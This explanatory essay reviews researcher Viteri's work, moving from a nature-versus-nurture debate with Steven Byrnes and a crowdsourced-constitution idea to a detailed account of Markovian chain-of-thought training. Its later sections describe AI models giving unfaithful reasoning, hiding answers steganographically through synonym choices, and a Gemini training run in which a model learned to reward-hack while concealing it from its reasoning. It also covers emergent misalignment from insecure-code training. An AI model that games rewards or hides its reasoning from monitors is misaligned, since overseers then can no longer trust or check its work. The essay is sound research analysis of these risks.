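Byrnes's main objection was that a human childhood depends on what is already in the child. A rock in a loving family just sits there. He then imagined an AI that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, and spends the next ten years playing against itself with the AlphaZero algorithm. It has the same home as a human child but learns only about chess. Children play with each other because they have a drive to play. Programmers would have to supply that drive for an AI to have a human-like childhood, and much of the result would then come from nature rather than upbringing.

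Viteri replied that evolution produced play because play is useful, and that a model might learn to play with other models because this would help it predict a shared environment. He considered the chess program less of an AI than GPT-4, since it couldn't cope with most environments. Byrnes thought this was circular, because it builds human-like abilities into the definition of AI. Viteri eventually conceded part of the point in an addendum to the forum version of the essay. He wrote that programmers do have to put something in, but that they can do it lightly, by shaping how the AI interacts with its environment. The copy on his own site lacks this addendum.

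Byrnes's clearest example was hunger. A child says "I'm hungry" because the child is hungry. A model that learns to predict video of a household would say it when people in the video usually do, and would ignore an internal hunger signal because it doesn't help predict the video. Viteri's loop could partly fix this by including the signal among the observations the model has to predict. But the model could predict its hunger without wanting to eat, and if it were always hungry, its predictions would be perfect. Byrnes attributed eating to reward, which animals respond to even if they have never seen another animal eat. Viteri suggested that decision transformers, which treat reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, might bring reward into his scheme, though he wasn't sure.

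Language raised a similar difficulty. Deaf people in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar, without having one to copy. Byrnes asked how transformers with random starting weights could do the same if their training contained no human language. Viteri first replied that people may learn from fewer examples, then agreed that this missed the point, since in these cases there are no examples. He proposed training models on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a model given a program f and its output f(x) would have to find an input y that produces the same output. Developers would then let several such models exchange messages, and Viteri suspected that they would invent a language. This answers Byrnes's question only as a conjecture, and it relies on designers to choose the problems and connect the models.

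Viteri also described a "kindergarten phase", in which language models exchange messages while learning from internet text. A dishonest model would lose its conversation partners and information that could improve its predictions, so he expected honest and efficient communication to prevail. Byrnes answered that he had known high-functioning sociopaths who communicated at least as much as anyone else. Viteri replied that selection removes sociopathy only to the extent that it reduces communication in the whole group, and that a sociopath who built a valuable company might increase communication. He acknowledged that this effect is hard to measure, which made his theory "conveniently hard to test".

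Byrnes then asked Viteri to imagine an AI that works exactly like a sociopath's brain, in a human-like body, with a loving family and a normal school. Byrnes expected it to grow up to be a sociopath, and Viteri agreed. Viteri then limited his claim to agents above some level of competence, α, above which nurture matters more than nature. He didn't say where α lies, and noted that "matters more than" also needed a precise meaning. Without both, no observed agent can refute the claim, because anyone can say the agent is below α.

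In reply, Byrnes cited twin and adoption studies, which suggest that parenting has little effect on adult personality outside cases of abuse or neglect. He also named competent but cruel people, including the physicist William Shockley. The second point is the stronger one against Viteri, because twin studies compare children with broadly similar brains and ordinary homes, while AI developers can vary a model's experience far more than parents can vary a child's.

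Later experiments support the narrower claim that training text can shape a model's values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on selected questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much text they saw about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent, and part of the effect survived later training. Neither experiment varied the architecture, so they don't show that nurture matters more than nature.

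### A constitution by debate

In May 2023, OpenAI invited ideas for giving the public a say in how AI behaves, and Viteri suggested crowdsourcing a constitution for a language model. His idea builds on Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then helps train itself on the results.

Under Viteri's scheme, each voter writes a constitution. GPT picks two, simulates a debate between the two sides and merges their constitutions into one that both would accept. It repeats this until a single constitution remains, so a thousand voters would need 999 merges. In a trial, the model invented constitutions for five groups: millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. It merged the first four into one and stopped before reaching the environmentalists.

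Viteri said that GPT had done little more than combine the groups' ideas, and hoped that more rounds would change this. But the merging also removed ideas. The conservative constitution began with tradition, the rule of law, limited government and personal responsibility, and only tradition remained in the final text. Gender equality, the first aim in the women's constitution, was also missing. The simulated debaters gave up their most distinctive demands without the agreement of anyone from those groups.

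Two readers, Quinn and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had related concerns. The scheme left too much to an opaque model, and it relied on the picture of different viewpoints that the model had absorbed from web text. They wanted people to contribute at every stage. Viteri agreed, and suggested letting voters replace any debate or merge with their own version. This could produce far too many constitutions to read, so a voter would instead write a paragraph, q, and the system would divide the vote among the constitutions by similarity:

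P(cᵢ) ∝ exp(−d(q, cᵢ)/τ),

where d is the distance between the paragraph and constitution cᵢ, and τ controls how widely the vote spreads. This gives people more control over the outcome, though the vote now depends on how a machine measures similarity between texts.

Viteri combined the idea with one by Zachary Robertson and applied for a grant with others at Stanford. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 applicants competed for ten grants. None of the ten funded projects matches Viteri's description, so the application was probably unsuccessful, though OpenAI doesn't list each team's members. The funded teams' findings support the readers' criticism. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, which is a problem for a constitution that people agree on once. One team found that combining AI with human steps,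 such as expert editing or a final vote, made its process efficient, and the public still saw it as trustworthy and legitimate.

The proposal also fits poorly with what Viteri had told Byrnes. He had called Constitutional AI "heavy-handed" and compared it to old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Crowdsourcing changes who writes the principles, but the model still learns from a written list. His comparison was also too harsh, because Constitutional AI doesn't fix each answer in advance. The model has to interpret general principles and learn from its own revisions, which is closer to the nurture Viteri favoured than to hand-coded rules.

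Viteri limited himself to three days' work on a later, more technical forum post. He warned that the calculations were sloppy and the last section unfinished. He thought he could have done much better if he had known anything about circuit complexity, the study of how many simple operations a computation needs.

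## Training a model to answer from its written reasoning alone

Viteri's most thoroughly tested work on language models concerns chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Writing out steps helps models with arithmetic and other problems that are hard to solve in one go. The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and an accurate record would help people check for mistakes or bad intentions. But the model can still see the question when it writes its answer, so it can ignore its reasoning and work from the question directly.

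*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Chatain and colleagues, 2024) starts from two findings from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that a misleading pattern in the prompt can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. For example, if the answer to every sample question is A, a model may also choose A for the next question but give other reasons for it. Lanham and colleagues found that changing a model's written reasoning may not change its answer.

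The paper's remedy is to remove the question before the model answers, so the model has to write down whatever it will need. The paper calls this Markovian, the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state.

Viteri wrote the paper with Max Lamparth, Clark Barrett and Peter Chatain, who was also in Stanford's computer science department. They do not state who did what, so Chatain's part is unclear. They first posted it in April 2024 and revised it repeatedly, for a time under the title *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, before publishing the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026), from the same conference, has a similar name but a different purpose. It limits how much text a model looks at while it reasons, which reduces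 the computation needed for long reasoning.

### A writer and a reader

A Markovian language model has a set of observations O, a set of states S, a starting state and two functions:

- u : O × S → Δ(S) takes an observation and the current state and writes a new state.
- π : S → Δ(O) predicts the next observation from the state alone.

Δ means the output is a probability distribution. Most experiments have only two observations, a question and its answer. The starting state is a prompt asking the model to work step by step, and the new state is the chain of thought. The same language model serves as both u, which writes the chain of thought, and π, which reads it without ever seeing the question.

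The design closely resembles the loop of observations, summaries and actions that Viteri described to Steven Byrnes in 2023. It probably developed from that loop, though the acknowledgements mention only unnamed precursors from Viteri's doctorate. Unlike the loop, Markovian training directly rewards the written reasoning.

The reward for a chain of thought, CoT, is

R = ln π(answer | CoT) − ln π(answer | CoT′),

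where CoT′ is the reasoning that the frozen original model writes for the same question. Suppose the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 37 percent after the new reasoning and 8 percent after the original model's. The logarithms are about −1 and −2.5, so the reward is 1.5.

In the final version, the model writes several chains of thought for a question, and training compares their rewards. It subtracts the batch's average reward from each one and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each chain an advantage, A. The model's weights θ then move in the direction

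E[A · ∇ ln u_θ(CoT | question) + ∇ ln π_θ(answer | CoT)].

The part with A improves the writer by making reasoning with an above-average reward more likely and other reasoning less likely. The other part improves the reader by making the correct answer more probable given the reasoning the model has just written. This second part appears because the writer and reader share weights, so changing θ changes both the chance of writing a piece of reasoning and the score it receives.

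A small example, which is not in the paper, shows what the comparison does. The baseline score is −2.5.

| Chain of thought | ln π(answer \| CoT) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −1.22 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. The published algorithm does not specify which kind to use, and the sample version gives 1, 0 and −1. Either way, the baseline does not affect the advantages, because all the chains in the batch share it and subtracting the average cancels it. The advantages would be the same with a baseline of −0.5, even though all three rewards would then be negative, meaning that every chain was worse than the original model's. The baseline still shows how far the model has improved, but it does not influence which reasoning the training favours.

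Training also applies a penalty that grows as the model's writing drifts from what the original model would be likely to write. Without this penalty, the model could move towards strange text that happens to raise the reader's score.

In earlier versions, the reader was a frozen copy of the original model, and only the writer learned. This made the results easier to interpret, because any improvement had to come from better reasoning text. When the reader learns too, some of the improvement may come from the reader adapting to the writer's habits, and the two have more opportunity to develop conventions that only they share.

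### How much the model loses without the question

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. After Markovian training, its accuracy rose from 19.6 to 57.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and from 36.1 to 79.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

The low starting scores partly reflect the unusual task. An untrained model has never had to answer a question it can't see, and its reasoning may leave out something the reader needs. The format also causes problems. In the early arithmetic experiments, up to 90 percent of the trained model's chains of thought contained the correct answer, yet the frozen reader gave each correct digit only about a 50 percent chance. Viteri and colleagues attribute this to the reader's uncertainty about what kind of text should follow the word "Answer:". Some of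 the improvement from 19.6 percent therefore probably comes from the model adapting to the format.

A better comparison is with a model that went through the same kind of training but still had access to the question. It averaged 70.2 percent across the question-answering tests, against 66.6 percent for the Markovian model, so removing the question lowered the average by 3.6 points. The gap was 13 points on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because exam questions contain more details and answer options than the model can record in its notes.

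The final algorithm is not clearly better than simpler variants, which outperformed it on GSM8K. In a 2025 version of the paper, which used a frozen reader, three training runs reached 58.2, 62.9 and 69.1 percent, all above the final version's 57.1. The 2025 runs also started from a higher score, 35.9 percent, so the set-ups are not directly comparable.

In one example from the arithmetic experiments, Mistral 7B had to add fifteen numbers below 100. Before training, it copied out the list and gave a total of 2,314, when the correct total was 1,020. After training, it was given a different list, added one number at a time, and reached 814, when the correct total was 824. The answer was still wrong, but a reader can find the mistake in the written steps. The model wrote 609 + 95 = 694 instead of 704, which made every later total ten too low.

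Results on ordinary text were much weaker. In the 2025 version, Llama read the first 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens of notes and then predicted the next 100 tokens from the notes alone. Training raised its accuracy from 8.2 to 10.5 percent, still below the 16.9 percent that the original Llama scored on the same stretch of an article without notes or any other context. Viteri and colleagues attribute the low starting score mainly to the format, in which article text had to follow the word "Answer:".

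The Wikipedia result matters because it is the only one of these tasks in which the notes were shorter than the text they had to predict. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their conceptual argument needs the notes to be shorter, since otherwise the writer could put the predicted text into them. On GSM8K, a chain of thought could be up to 150 tokens long, while the answer is usually a single number. They found that the model did not skip the working, because the answers were too hard to predict without it. This explanation is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but less so for multiple-choice questions, where a model may know the right letter at once and can pass it on in one token.

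The reasoning can also be long enough to hold the whole question. The first arithmetic experiments allowed 400 tokens of reasoning for questions of at most 70 tokens, which the authors admitted was "far from being a compression". If the writer copies out the question, the reader can answer from that copy and ignore the rest of the reasoning.

### Damaging the reasoning

To test whether the model depends on its chain of thought, Viteri and colleagues damaged the text and measured how much worse the model did. They deleted characters, replaced characters at random, and cut text from the beginning or the end. They then compared the Markovian model with the model that could see the question.

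The damage hurt the Markovian model by 25.0 points more than the other model on ARC-Challenge, but by 1.5 points less on arithmetic. Viteri and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that Markovian training makes a model rely more on its reasoning.

Much of this difference follows from the design. When its reasoning becomes unreadable, the comparison model can reread the question, while the Markovian model has nothing else to use. On a science question, the comparison model can often recover by answering directly. The arithmetic result fits this explanation, because neither model can add fifteen numbers in one step, so both need the written working and the gap disappears. The tests confirm that removing the question prevents this kind of recovery, but they provide much less evidence that training changed how the model uses the text.

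In the arithmetic experiments, cutting the last tenth of the reasoning began to hurt predictions fairly early in training. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the model puts crucial steps or intermediate results there. The total also appears in the last lines, so the same cut would hurt a model that had learned only to copy the final number.

Making reasoning fragile conflicts somewhat with making it easy to learn. In the first version of the paper, Viteri and his co-authors hoped that a capable reader would correct slips in the working, so that one error would not ruin an otherwise good attempt. They found little of this in models of about seven billion parameters. They also recognised that a reader able to repair errors would depend less on the exact text, which would work against their aim. Models should get better at such repairs as they improve, so the fragility may not last.

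### Sufficient reasoning and faithful reasoning

Viteri and colleagues call their aim informativeness, which requires only that the written reasoning is enough to produce the answer. Faithful reasoning would also have to give the model's actual reasons for the answer. The researchers do not claim that the text reproduces everything that happens inside the model.

Reasoning can easily be informative without showing why the model chose its answer. Suppose a model picks B because B was correct in the previous five questions, then writes a plausible scientific argument that ends with "so the answer is B". The reader sees only this argument and answers B. If B is correct, the reward is high, and damaging the text would change the answer, so the reasoning passes every test of informativeness even though the real reason for the choice appears nowhere in it. The bottleneck doesn't prevent this because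 it only limits what the reader sees when answering. The model goes wrong earlier, while writing the reasoning, when it can still see the whole prompt.

The method is still useful when a task needs more steps than a model can carry out internally. The model then has to work through the task in writing, and the Markovian design ensures that the answer comes from what it wrote. The guarantee is weakest when the model could have answered without writing anything.

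The model writing the reasoning might also use steganography, hiding the answer in its choice of words while the reasoning looks ordinary. Steganography had caused Viteri's earlier translations between human and machine beliefs to fail. Viteri and colleagues argue that the penalty for drifting from the original model and the natural tendencies of gradient descent discourage this in practice. But a very small code would be enough for a multiple-choice test, since two choices between equally natural synonyms can identify one of four letters.

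Their evidence against such codes comes from giving Llama's reasoning to other models. As training went on, the reasoning also became more useful to Mistral, Phi 3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. A code private to Llama would not have helped them. However, if a chain of thought ends by stating the answer, any model that can copy will benefit from it, even if it can't follow the steps. The result is good evidence that the answer is stated openly rather than in code, at least for models of this size. Larger models might develop codes that these could not, and might share conventions that people would miss.

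The first version of the paper illustrated that last problem by including its own abstract, compressed into a nearly unreadable string of abbreviations, and a reconstruction by the language model Claude 3. Claude recovered the method and most of the argument, but expanded "MT", which evidently stood for Markovian training, as "Motivate-Then-Predict". A language model can therefore get information from a text that tells a person very little. The authors suggested using weaker readers, a variety of readers, or readers that imitate the intended audience.

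They describe a test in which people would read the reasoning and try to predict the answer, but they did not run it, citing the cost and logistics. They used transfer between models as a substitute. They also suggest that people's success at predicting the answer could become part of the reward.

In an appendix, the authors return to the diamond example from the work on eliciting latent knowledge. An AI would be rewarded for sending messages that help a person predict future camera frames. A false message can still predict faked footage, as with the ontology maps. The authors accept that their approach favours the human simulator.

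The paper's impact statement claims more broadly that better foresight may lead to better values, but none of the experiments provides evidence for or against this. The statement defines values as opinions about how to act so that "the collective system can attain better foresight", so the link is partly true by definition.

### Reasoning under other kinds of pressure

Markovian training rewards a model for putting useful information into its reasoning. Training can also discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

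Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself. During training, the features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

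The model in Google's run could carry out a hack without mentioning it in its reasoning. Under a Markovian design, a model whose hack depended on details of the task would have to include those details in its written reasoning. But a general habit of cheating can be stored in the weights, and the model can act on it without writing it down.

In the experiments by Viteri and colleagues, training did not favour using a code, because writing the answer openly earned just as much reward. If developers also penalised certain contents, training could favour disguising that information when the model still needed it. The transfer to GPT-2 occurred without such a penalty, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with one.

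Some current models may also be better at disguising their reasoning than Llama 3.1 8B. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any other model as of October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not yet exist.
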